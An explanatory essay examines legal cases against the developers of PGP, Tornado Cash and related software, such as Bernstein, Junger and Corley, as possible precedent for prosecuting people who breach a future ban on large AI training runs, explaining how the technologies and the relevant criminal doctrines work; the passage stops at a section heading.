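# Prosecuting developers of decentralized software as a precedent for banned AI training

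## How the software works and what makes an act a crime

Since the 1990s, governments have investigated, and in a few cases prosecuted, people who wrote software that anyone can run and no one fully controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. US officials investigated him for years over its spread abroad but never charged him. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits. A Dutch court convicted one of its developers, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business.

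These cases depend on how far a programmer is responsible for what strangers do with a program. They may also come to matter for AI. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Such a treaty would need laws against large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. If a scattered group of volunteers or an open-source project broke the ban, prosecutors would have to consider the people who wrote the code, those who published it, those who organised the run and those who lent their computers. "Rogue AI training" here means training by people in breach of a ban, not an AI acting on its own.

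### What PGP does

PGP encrypts a message so that only the intended reader can decrypt it. Each user's computer generates two linked numbers, a public key to give out and a private key to keep secret. When Alice writes to Bob, her copy of PGP generates a one-time key, encrypts the message with it, and then encrypts the one-time key with Bob's public key. Only Bob's private key can recover the one-time key, which then decrypts the message. Alice can also sign her message with her private key, and Bob can check the signature with her public key. All of this happens on the users' own machines, so once Zimmermann had released the program, he had no part in the messages people sent with it and could not read them.

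### One deposit and one withdrawal

Tornado Cash deals with a different privacy problem. It runs mainly on Ethereum, a public ledger that a network of independent computers keeps in common. Accounts on Ethereum have addresses instead of names, but anyone can read every payment to and from an address, so a single link between a name and an address exposes the whole history. Tuminelli, Pieper and Van Valkenburgh (2025), in *Expert Report of Coin Center and DeFi Education Fund*, give the example of a traveller who pays for airport Wi-Fi in cryptocurrency and so reveals all her earlier and later payments. (Their two organisations are advocacy groups and wrote for Pertsev's defence, so the report argues a side, though its account of the technology is mostly uncontroversial.)

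In older mixers, users sent their coins to an operator, who sent other coins out to new addresses. The operator could steal the money and always knew who had paid whom. *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy* (Nadler and Schär, 2023) calls this the custodial model and distinguishes it from Tornado Cash, which uses smart contracts instead of an operator. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs automatically when someone sends it a transaction.

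Suppose Alice wants to pass one ether, Ethereum's currency, through the mixer. Her computer picks two long random numbers, k and r, and feeds them into a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short fingerprint and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The result is her commitment:

C = H₁(k‖r)

The sign ‖ means that the two numbers are joined end to end. Alice then sends C and her ether to the pool contract. Everyone can see C, but she keeps k and r secret. If she loses them, she can't get the money back, and anyone who learns them can take it.

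The user's own device generates the secret that unlocks a Tornado Cash deposit, and the secret never leaves that device. No operator holds a record that connects Alice's deposit with her withdrawal, so the police cannot get one by serving a warrant on an operator. Lawyers have tended to get slightly wrong how the secret is created. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the appeal over the US sanctions on Tornado Cash, Judge Don Willett (2024) wrote that depositors "receive" keys or a password, and the law firm Foley & Lardner describes Tornado Cash as generating the note that unlocks the funds.

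The contract keeps a list with room for 1,048,576 commitments and puts C in the next free place. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues for twenty rounds until one number is left, the root R. Changing any entry would change R, so R stands for the whole list.

To withdraw, Alice creates a new address, A. Her computer calculates a second fingerprint, φ = H₂(k), and builds a zero-knowledge proof, P, which lets anyone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the statement is that Alice knows a k and an r whose commitment is on the list behind R, and that φ comes from the same k. The proof does not show which commitment is hers. She sends A, R, P and φ to the contract. If P is valid and φ has not been used before, the contract pays one ether to A and records φ as spent, which stops Alice from withdrawing twice. P is also calculated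 using A, so a thief who intercepts the message cannot substitute his own address.

Alice's privacy depends on how many other people use the same pool. If 1,000 people have each deposited one ether, any withdrawal could belong to any of them, as Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crypto privacy after sanctions* explains. If she is the only depositor, anyone can trace her money. Each pool accepts only one fixed amount so that withdrawals can't be matched to deposits by size. Nadler and Schär counted almost $8.6 billion in deposits by the end of August 2022, about three quarters of it in the 100-ether pool. They also cite estimates by analytics firms that nearly 30% of the funds came from illicit activity. If that share holds for the whole total, about $2.5 billion in illicit funds became hard for investigators to trace, but most of the money had no known link to crime.

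### The parts around the pool

Storm, Pertsev and their colleagues could at first update the pool contracts, but they gave up that power in 2020. At least twenty contracts then became immutable, meaning that nobody, including the developers, can change them or switch them off. Willett attributes this to a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. The ceremony also protected depositors from fraud. Zero-knowledge proofs of this kind need starting values made from random data, and anyone who kept all of that data could forge a proof. Nadler and Schär explain that 1,114 people therefore added random data in turn, which makes forgery impossible as long as at least one of them threw their share away. This protection doesn't affect who can rewrite a contract, since a contract with secure starting values could still have an owner able to change it. The developers lost control of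 the pools because they chose to give up the power to update them.

The website that most people would picture as Tornado Cash helped users make their secrets, build their proofs and send their transactions. Somebody had to host it and could alter it. Tuminelli and colleagues compare it to early tax software that fills in the forms and leaves the taxpayer to file them. They stress that users can reach the contracts by typing commands on their own computers, and that anyone can build a rival site. Both points are true, but they show what users could do without the developers' website and give little indication of how many managed without it. That number seems more useful for judging what the developers contributed.

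Every Ethereum transaction requires a fee, and Alice's new address has no ether to pay it. If she sends ether there from her old address, she recreates the link she was trying to break. A relayer is a third party who submits the withdrawal for her, pays the network fee and keeps a cut. In a simplified example from Willett, a user withdraws 100 ether, the network fee is one and the relayer charges two, so the user receives 97. The relayer never has custody of the money and cannot redirect it. Relayers are optional, and some users withdraw without one.

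After the pools became immutable, the developers announced an organisation whose members vote by holding TORN, a token that people can buy and sell like any other cryptocurrency. A person has to stake TORN to join the official list of relayers, which is a smart contract that can be changed. For most withdrawals that go through a relayer, this contract collects a further fee and pays it to holders who have locked up their TORN to vote. Those holders can approve new projects and change optional features, but they cannot change the pools. According to Willett, most TORN holders never registered to vote.

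After 2020, no one could alter the core of Tornado Cash, but people could still alter the website, relayer list and voting system around it, and the relayer list brought in money. Much of the later argument is about which of these parts a court should look at.

### Training a model on scattered computers

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it performs well on examples. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. FLOPS, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures operations per second. A computer network that performed 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about four months to reach 10²⁵.

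Large training runs used to take place in one building because the chips had to exchange data constantly over very fast links. Newer methods let separate copies of a model learn from different data and share results far less often, in some cases 500 times less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two results of this change that policy debates confuse. Distributed training uses several distant sites coordinated by one central party. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and a prosecutor could easily identify the company in charge. Decentralised training uses computers contributed by a community, and in its full form has no central coordinator. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents.

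INTELLECT-1 had many contributors but also a company behind it. A training run can be centralised because all the copies of the model synchronise through one server, or because one organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines. In a run that avoided both, the participants' computers would have to coordinate among themselves, accept newcomers without anyone's approval and continue when some drop out. When Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025, no training protocol had achieved this, though developers had stated it as a goal. The researchers thought such a design was closer to a blockchain such as Ethereum than to ordinary training.

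It is uncertain how much computing power volunteers could pool. Folding@home, a project that borrowed home computers for medical research, at its peak passed 10¹⁸ operations a second with some 280,000 graphics chips. That figure is not a reliable guide for AI, which places quite different demands on the machines. The largest companies were also expected to stay ahead, and the decentralised models of the time performed worse than others of similar size.

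### The legal building blocks

A crime normally needs a prohibited act. For example, driving without a licence is an offence, but owning a car or reading a book about driving is not, and the same trip is lawful with a licence. Section 1960, the US federal crime of running an unlicensed money transmitting business, works in a similar way, as presumably would a ban on training above a FLOP limit without a permit. The drafters of such a ban would have to choose its verb carefully, because "train", "assist training" and "publish training code" would cover very different people.

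Most serious crimes also require a mental element, which is what the accused must have known, intended or accepted. A diner who takes someone else's umbrella by mistake is not a thief, even though he does the same thing a thief would. The required mental state varies between legal systems and offences. Some offences require that the accused wanted the result, others that he knew of it. Dutch law often requires only conditional intent, which a person has if he knowingly accepts a considerable chance that the result will follow. The choice of standard can decide a developer's case, because the author of a popular privacy tool will nearly always know that some criminals use it but will rarely want them to.

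The principal is the person who commits the crime, and an accomplice is someone who deliberately helps. If a man lends his neighbour a ladder knowing that the neighbour plans to burgle a house with it, the neighbour is the principal and the lender is an accomplice. A shop that sold the same ladder to a stranger is neither. Developers usually compare themselves to the shop, but unlike the shop, some developers keep maintaining their product after they learn that people use it to commit crimes. A prosecutor can also try to avoid the comparison by charging the developer as the principal in an offence that consists of running the business itself.

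In American law, agreeing to commit a crime is a separate crime, called conspiracy. Two friends who plan to rob a shop, and buy masks for it, can be guilty even if the police stop them on the way. Prosecutors like the charge because it lets them charge people who did different parts of a job, or whose plan was never carried out. According to Foley & Lardner, all three counts against Storm were for conspiracy: to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Dutch law punishes an agreement alone only for a short list of serious offences, so Dutch prosecutors had to base their case against Pertsev on what he did.

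### Writing, publishing, running and using

People who argue about developers often say "the code" when they mean one of four separate acts. The table lists these acts for each technology. Its last column is an analogy, not settled law. In that column, "open weights" means a trained model's numerical parameters, published for anyone to download and run.

| Act | PGP | Tornado Cash | AI training |
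|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Zimmermann programs the encryption | The developers program the pool contracts | A researcher programs a training method |
| Publishing it | He releases the program | They post the source code | Someone posts the training code or open weights |
| Running a service with it | Nobody needs to | Someone hosts the website or relays withdrawals | Someone coordinates a run on other people's computers |
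| Using it | Alice encrypts a letter | Alice deposits and withdraws | Someone trains a model, or runs a finished one |

Guidance issued in 2019 by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network treats a person who provides an anonymising service as a money transmitter, but not a person who provides only anonymising software. Nadler and Schär interpret this as leaving mixers like Tornado Cash outside the rules, though they concede that the legal status of such mixers is less clear than that of mixers with an operator.

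Some cases fit more than one row. A program on a disk does nothing until someone runs it, but a smart contract can be used as soon as its author uploads it to Ethereum, so the upload both publishes the code and puts it into operation. Someone who lends a computer to a decentralised training run both uses the software and supplies part of the service on which everyone else in the run depends. In Storm's trial, the two sides disagreed about which row he belonged in. His lawyers said he had written privacy software, while the technology writer Molly White reports in *The Tornado Cash case* that prosecutors maintained he had gone from developing software to operating a service. After the verdict, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, described a business that had moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds.

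There are four competing views of developer liability. Tuminelli and colleagues, like the cryptographers of the 1990s, hold that code is speech and that its author is no more to blame for a stranger's crime than a carmaker is for a driver who uses the car as a weapon. In Storm's case, New York prosecutors took the view that speech has little to do with liability once a developer helps to run a service and profits from it, because running a service is conduct. The Dutch court went further in Pertsev's case and held that a person who builds and maintains a tool that conceals the origin of criminal money can thereby commit money laundering himself. Supporters of export control, and of the research limits in the draft treaty on superintelligence, hold that some technical knowledge is dangerous enough for the law to restrict its publication before anyone has misused it.

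## The view that publishing code is speech, and the PGP investigation

Many programmers and civil-liberties lawyers think that an author should be free to publish code, and that only the people who commit crimes with it should answer for them. They start from the fact that people read code as well as run it. Harold Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT, illustrated this for a US court with square roots. The square root of 10 is the number whose square is 10, but that definition doesn't show how to find it. An ancient method finds it by guessing a number, averaging the guess with 10 divided by the guess, and repeating the process with the result. A first guess of 3 leads to 3.1667 and then to 3.1623, which is right to four decimal places. Abelson wrote out the method in both English and Lisp, a programming language. A programmer gets the same idea from both versions, and the Lisp version is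 more exact. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, quoted his example and compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations.

Source code is the text of a program in a language that people can read. A compiler, which is another program, has to translate it into object code, a string of ones and zeros, before a computer can run it. If source code conveys ideas, then the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, ought to cover it. According to *Encryption Source Code* (2000), the lawyer Lee Tien argued that the amendment should presumptively cover every act in which a speaker tries to make a hearer understand something through the conventional meaning of what he says. A programmer who posts code for colleagues to study does this, even if somebody else downloads the same file only to run it.

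An author also has no control over what strangers do with a published program. Zimmermann's lead lawyer, Philip Dubois, pointed out in *Dubois' correspondence* that his client could have stopped other people from sending PGP abroad only by never releasing it. A prosecutor who blamed him anyway would have to argue that he should have foreseen the export, and The Ethical Spectacle (1995), an online magazine, expected the government to argue this. But someone who writes a chemistry textbook or a guide to locks can foresee misuse just as well, so a rule that blamed authors for foreseeable misuse would reach far beyond software.

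Limits on publication also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Zimmermann told a court in 1996, in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, that Amnesty International used PGP and that the software protected witnesses to human rights abuses in the Balkans, Burma, Guatemala and Tibet. One of his supporters, Danny Weitzner of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, conceded in Reason's *Code Blues* that criminals would use it too. But he thought it wrong to give up everyone's privacy for an ineffective way of policing terrorists and mobsters.

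A licensing system can silence people even when officials never refuse a licence. Fletcher cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they did not voice their complaints about export control because they depended on the goodwill of the people who ran it. Peter Junger, a law professor, declared that he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules.

The argument is persuasive about authors who explain something to readers, but its supporters want more protection than American law gives, even for print. The appeals court in *Universal v Corley*, a 2001 case about a program for copying DVDs, cited earlier decisions that refused to protect instructions for evading taxes and for building a bomb, and one that protected a magazine's description of a dangerous sex act. The author of a manual can therefore sometimes be held responsible for its instructions,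 and calling code speech does not by itself put all the blame on the user.

### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Zimmermann wrote PGP because he feared that encryption would soon be illegal. A 1991 Senate bill contained a non-binding resolution that, if it had become binding, would have forced manufacturers to build "trap doors" into secure communications equipment so that the government could read anyone's messages. He missed five mortgage payments while finishing the program and gave it away in June 1991. Someone else posted it to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. According to Dubois, Zimmermann meant PGP for Americans, but measures to keep it in the country failed and it soon spread around the world.

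At the time, US law classed encryption software as a munition. Under the Arms Export Control Act and State Department regulations, nobody could export it without a licence. Customs Service agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993 to ask about the "export" of PGP. Later that year, a federal prosecutor in San Jose, California, told him he was the target of a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to charge someone.

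In September 1993 investigators sent subpoenas to ViaCrypt, a Phoenix firm that had just agreed to sell a commercial version of PGP, and Austin Code Works, a Texas publisher that was preparing *Moby Crypto*, a collection of source code for encryption methods. Steele (1993) reported in *Crypto Witchhunt?* that most of this code had already appeared in print and that the new edition differed mainly in being machine-readable. Both companies said they sold, or intended to sell, only within the United States. Shari Steele, the EFF's director of legal services, advised everyone involved to hand over the documents. She also passed on a message from the EFF's head, who thought a free-speech defence might apply if prosecutors charged Zimmermann merely because he had published PGP in the United States and it had ended up overseas.

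Customs agents questioned Zimmermann again on 9 November 1994, when he landed at Dulles airport near Washington after speaking about public policy in Europe. *Zimmermann interrogated without counsel* (Zimmermann, 1994) reproduces the letter of complaint that his lawyer, Kenneth Bass, sent to the Customs Service. Bass wrote that an agent searched Zimmermann's luggage, questioned him about his travels and the possible export of PGP, and continued after he objected to answering without a lawyer. The agent also told him to expect the same every time he came home until the investigation ended. This is the defence's account, though Zimmermann later repeated the main points under penalty of perjury.

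Meanwhile MIT Press was preparing a book, *PGP: Source Code and Internals*, that contained all the code needed to build the program. It was printed in a typeface that scanners could read, so a foreign buyer could scan the pages, compile the text and run PGP. In January 1995 the press asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt from export control. When no answer came, it wrote again with a ten-day deadline, and it published the book in March for $55. By July 1996 the department had still not replied. Zimmermann had heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency could not agree. Restricting the book would have meant censoring print, but the agencies would have struggled to explain why they allowed its export while treating the same text on a disk as a weapon.

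The case against Zimmermann had other weaknesses. Prosecutors would have needed to prove that he exported PGP or conspired with others to do so, and he had not uploaded it. They would also have needed to persuade a court that posting a file on the internet counted as exporting it. No court had ruled on this, and Dubois objected that legislatures should make new law, not prosecutors in a criminal trial. The Act also punished only a person who "willfully" broke it, and the attempts to keep PGP inside the United States, though ineffective, would have helped the defence on that point.

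Press accounts differ on how long Zimmermann might have spent in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* gives 51 months and Reason gives four years, while Dubois wrote of up to ten years and a fine of up to $1 million. Dubois was right about the maximum, which Congress set at ten years and $1 million for each violation in 1985, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports* (2012). Congress didn't raise the prison term to 20 years until 2010. The journalists were probably reporting the sentence that a first offender could expect, since 51 months matches the top of a range in the federal sentencing guidelines.

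On 11 January 1996 the prosecutor in charge, William Keane, faxed Dubois to say that the investigation was over and his office would not prosecute Zimmermann. The office told the press it had declined to prosecute "any individuals" over the Usenet posting and would not discuss its reasons. According to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), Keane had consulted the Justice Department and other officials in the administration, and the prosecutors warned people not to interpret the decision as a change of policy.

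### Why prosecutors dropped the case

Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, suggested several reasons why the government did not prosecute Zimmermann. Zimmermann may not have broken the law. The government may have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. It may also have wanted to avoid a public argument about whether citizens have a right to private communication. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times said that the same code could legally be exported in print, and that PGP was already everywhere.

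If the only difficulty had been that Zimmermann did not upload PGP, prosecutors could still have charged the person who did. They investigated a second person, whom Dubois declined to name, but did not charge that person either. They may have lacked proof of who had done what, but the wording of the press statement fits better with doubt about whether posting PGP was a crime for anyone.

When President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department in December 1996, the department wrote a special definition of "export" for encryption software. It covered making the software available on any internet site that people abroad could reach, unless the publisher took adequate precautions. This also suggests that the old definition didn't clearly cover Usenet, since the department would otherwise have had less need for a new one.

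Fear of a constitutional ruling probably played a smaller part in the decision to end the investigation, because two other people had already sued over the export rules and letting Zimmermann go could not prevent a ruling. Still, he would have been an awkward defendant for the government in a test case, since he had given away a privacy tool and human rights workers admired him. The spread of PGP explains little about the timing of the decision, since it had already happened when the investigation began. The deadline for bringing charges is a likelier reason. Federal prosecutors generally have five years, and for a posting in June 1991 that period was about to run out. The prosecutors never explained their decision, and none of this evidence proves why they made it.

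Zimmermann was never charged, so no court ruled on his case and it set no binding legal precedent. The day after the investigation closed, Dubois warned his readers that exporting encryption software was still illegal and that they would probably face prosecution if they did it. Lawyers and programmers who call the PGP case a victory for free speech are describing a political precedent, in which officials investigated a popular author for three years, met organised opposition and backed down. Zimmermann needed donations from around the world and a team of lawyers, most of whom worked largely without pay. A developer with less support might have given up long before the investigation closed.

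### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

The rulings on code as speech came from lawsuits against the government by people who were not accused of a crime. Phil Karn, a software engineer, set out to show that the government treated code on paper differently from code on disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in the back. The department said yes. A week later he asked about a diskette containing the same source code, and the department said he would need a licence because the diskette was a munition. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and went to court in September 1995.

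In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) rejected the whole claim. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government put on its list of munitions. Karn could still raise his constitutional rights, and Richey assumed for the sake of argument that source code was speech. But he found that the rule was content-neutral, meaning that its purpose had nothing to do with the ideas the code expressed. Judges apply a more lenient test to such rules, which comes from *United States v. O'Brien*. In that 1968 case, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government had reasons for protecting draft cards that were unrelated to his message.

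On appeal, EPIC, a privacy organisation that was not a party to the case, filed an *amicus brief* describing the diskette as text and the licence as a condition on publishing it, with criminal penalties for anyone who published before getting one. The appeals court never decided who was right. The Commerce Department had taken over the rules by then, and in 1997 the court sent the case back to the lower court.

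Daniel Bernstein's challenge succeeded, at least for a time. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that the government controlled encryption programs but not hash functions, the one-way calculations that Tornado Cash also uses. He thought the distinction absurd and wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned any suitable hash function into a method of encryption, to show why. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the source code, an explanation of it in English, or his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. He sued in February 1995. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel became the first judge to hold that source code is speech, according to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, and she later struck down both the State Department's rules and the Commerce Department's.

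In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one. Fletcher's majority opinion based the decision on prior restraint, the legal term for a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. American judges distrust such rules more than almost any others, because people censor themselves to please the official in charge and because it is hard to tell when he is abusing his power. Under the Commerce Department's rules, officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could instead refer the matter to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could not go to court. Fletcher concluded that the government could hold up a scientist's publication indefinitely without clear criteria.

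The government replied that it cared only about what the software did, not the ideas in it. Fletcher was not persuaded. She noted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and the government's theory would then let officials require licenses for ordinary speech too.

She stressed, however, that the holding was narrow. The majority did not say that all software is expressive or that Congress could never forbid the publication of encryption software, and it gave no opinion on object code. A licensing scheme with definite criteria, short deadlines and a right to go to court might have survived. Snuffle was also an easy case. It filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function. PGP was a finished product that people downloaded to use, so a judge could have agreed with the ruling on Snuffle and still treated PGP differently.

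Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, thought the majority had treated an exception as the rule. Academics do exchange source code to discuss ideas, he wrote, but most people can't read it and don't want to; they want to keep their messages secret. He compared exporting source code to supplying people with an encryption machine in parts. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional in his own case, but not that they were invalid for everyone. Nelson's description of what most people want from encryption code seems to fit most of PGP's users. It answers Fletcher's point about officials with unlimited discretion less well, because that discretion would be a problem even if only one applicant in a hundred were a scientist.

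On 30 September 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999) withdrew Fletcher's opinion and announced that a larger panel would rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules. From January 2000, people could post open-source encryption code online without a licence, as long as they notified the government. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel that April. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 Patel held that he lacked standing because the rules no longer affected him enough for him to sue. Lawyers still cite Fletcher's opinion for its reasoning, but it has not been binding since 1999.

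Junger's case produced the ruling that lasted. He taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website for his students. The Commerce Department said four of his five programs needed a licence. It let him export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but not as an electronic file if it contained the controlled code. A trial judge ruled against him, holding that source code was mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, unanimously reversed.

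Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, compared source code with a musical score, which most of the public cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protected source code even though it also had a practical function. A court should consider that function when it weighs the government's reasons for a restriction. The government would need to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it, though Martin accepted that national security could outweigh free speech. He did not do the weighing himself, because the rules had just changed, and he sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new ones. The ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* celebrated the ruling as a great day for programmers, with some reason, but Martin had left open how strong that protection was.

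### Universal City Studios v. Corley

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, took up that question in 2001. Film studios sold DVDs with an encryption system, CSS, that let only licensed players show the film. DeCSS was a small program that removed the encryption. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted it on his website, and the studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law against supplying tools that break such protection. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered him to take DeCSS down and to stop knowingly linking to other sites that offered it. The Second Circuit upheld the order.

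The judges in *Corley* accepted nearly everything that Bernstein and Junger had argued. They said that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that a recipe is still speech although the cook needs an oven. They went further than Fletcher by counting object code as speech, since experienced programmers can sometimes read it. But they distinguished programs from recipes. A recipe produces nothing until a person has read it, understood it and cooked, whereas a program can do its work after a single click by someone who understands none of it, and the results can spread around the world moments later. They therefore treated code as having both an expressive part that informs readers and a functional part that instructs a machine.

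Under the test that followed, a judge first asks whether the thing the government is regulating contains any speech. If it does, the judge asks whether the government can justify its rule without referring to the content of that speech. In Corley's case, the court thought it could, because the ban on DeCSS applied whether or not anyone learned anything from reading the code. The judges compared it with a ban on selling skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would not become censorship just because some keys had slogans on them.

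A content-neutral rule must then serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The court found that protecting copyrighted films was a substantial interest unrelated to silencing programmers. The dispute was mostly about the burden. Corley's lawyers could not suggest a way to let him share the ideas in DeCSS without also making the working program available worldwide.

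The court rejected the claim that only users should answer for crimes. It conceded that the government could punish only the people who copied films, but held that a content-neutral rule does not have to be the least restrictive one available. The court relied on Kaplan's account of how copying had changed. A pirate selling copies of a book once needed a printing press, and the copyright holder could trace the copies back to him. By contrast, everyone who received DeCSS could both copy films perfectly and pass on the program, so by the time the studios found one user there might be thousands more. Kaplan concluded that publishing the program was close enough to the eventual harm to justify legal action against the publisher.

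Kaplan allowed liability for linking only on clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for the link knew the program was on the other site, knew that nobody could lawfully offer it, and kept the link in order to spread the program. Corley wanted the court to require an intention to cause harm as well. The Second Circuit refused to add that requirement, and left open whether even Kaplan's conditions were necessary.

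*Corley* leaves publishers of code with much less protection than the phrase "code is speech" suggests. Almost every program does something, so a government that wants to restrict one can nearly always say that it objects to what the program does. It must then meet the three conditions, which are far easier to satisfy than the test for a rule aimed at ideas. That test requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means. The judges acknowledged that they had to choose between impairing some communication and tolerating some unlawful decryption, and said that this policy choice belonged to Congress.

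The decision also has limits. Corley faced a civil order to remove a file, not prison. More importantly, Congress had passed a law specifically against supplying tools like DeCSS. The court held that such a law could be constitutional, not that publishing a dangerous program is a crime when no law forbids it.

Prosecutors tried Roman Storm in federal court in Manhattan, where trial judges must follow the Second Circuit's decision in *Corley* even if they find Fletcher and Martin more persuasive. A judge there could accept that Tornado Cash's source code is speech and still allow a prosecution over what the software did for its users, as long as the charge did not depend on the ideas in the code. This removes a developer's simplest defence, that code is speech, but prosecutors must still find a criminal law that fits his conduct.

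None of these decisions dealt with AI training, so how they would apply to it is a matter of inference. The reasoning in *Corley* depends heavily on the fact that DeCSS worked with a single click. Training code produces a large model only with a great deal of computing power, so a judge might see it as closer to a blueprint than to DeCSS. A publisher of open weights would have a weaker case, because people with suitable hardware can run them at once and a file of several billion numbers conveys very little to a human reader. A law requiring researchers to get a licence before publishing training methods would run into Fletcher's objections. The government could try to meet them with clear criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, or it could try to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. The US government persuaded a judge in 1979 that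 an article on the hydrogen bomb might cause such damage, but courts rarely accept that argument, and the government did not even make it about Snuffle.

### The removal and return of the Tornado Cash code

The question of publication came up again on 8 August 2022, when the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash and forbade Americans to deal with it. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's open-source software, removed the project's source code the same day and suspended the accounts of several developers. The Treasury had not publicly ordered it to, but companies can face heavy fines for breaching sanctions even by mistake, so they have good reason to remove too much. The First Amendment did not protect the developers from GitHub, because it restrains only the government.

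Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had used the code in his teaching. Later that month he put copies back on GitHub under his own name. The EFF represented him. In effect he was asking the government whether a professor could publish the source code of a sanctioned program, much as Karn had done with his diskette.

This time the government gave way within weeks. In guidance of 13 September 2022, the Treasury said that the sanctions did not stop Americans from copying the code, posting it for others to view, discussing it, teaching it or printing it in a textbook. GitHub restored the original code later that month, at first in read-only form. The Treasury's permission applied "absent additional facts", and an agency can withdraw guidance more easily than a court can abandon a precedent. Even so, the guidance went further than anything Zimmermann or Bernstein had obtained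 from officials in the early 1990s. It did not cover transactions with the mixer itself, so an American who sent any ether through the pool contracts would still break the law.

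## The view that running a service is conduct, and the case against Roman Storm

From September 2022, an American could legally post the source code of Tornado Cash but could not send ether through the mixer. Prosecutors in Manhattan drew a similar line when they charged Roman Storm in August 2023. They accused him of running a business and treated the code as its equipment. A restaurant owner needs a health permit even if every dish on the menu comes from a cookbook whose author needed none. Similarly, a banker who knowingly moves stolen money cannot defend himself by pointing out that the bank's software is speech.

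In the IRS's *Tornado Cash founders charged with money laundering and sanctions violations* (2023), prosecutors alleged that Storm and his co-founder Roman Semenov created the core features of Tornado Cash, paid for its critical infrastructure, promoted it and made millions of dollars from it. They also alleged that Storm and Semenov made no attempt to identify their customers and carried on after hacking victims complained to them. Agents arrested Storm in Washington State the day the indictment became public. Semenov, a Russian national, remained at large.

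Prosecutors distinguished writing software from running a service less sharply than their theory suggests. They based the charges on the "creation, operation, and promotion" of Tornado Cash, and creation includes programming. Conspiracy law allows this because an act that is lawful in itself, like buying a mask, can be a step in carrying out a criminal plan. A developer who also runs a service therefore can't expect a court to disregard his programming.

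### The three charges

Each count alleged a conspiracy, so prosecutors had to prove that Storm and at least one other person agreed to commit the crime, and that he joined the agreement knowing its purpose and intending to help achieve it. They did not have to prove that he had moved any criminal's money himself.

Money laundering, in the form relevant here, means carrying out a financial transaction with the proceeds of a serious crime, knowing that the money comes from some crime and that the transaction is designed to hide the money's source or owner. Someone who passes a friend's stolen cash through his own bank account to disguise it commits this offence. Conspiracy to launder money carries up to 20 years in prison.

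Prosecutors brought the sanctions charge under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President block the property of foreign people and groups and forbid dealings with them. The United States had blocked the Lazarus Group, a team of hackers working for North Korea. Only a wilful violation is a crime, so prosecutors had to prove that Storm knew the dealings were unlawful. This charge also carries up to 20 years in prison.

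Conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business carries a maximum sentence of five years. It was the least serious charge against Storm, but it matched the prosecutors' theory most closely because the offence consists of running a business.

### How section 1960 works

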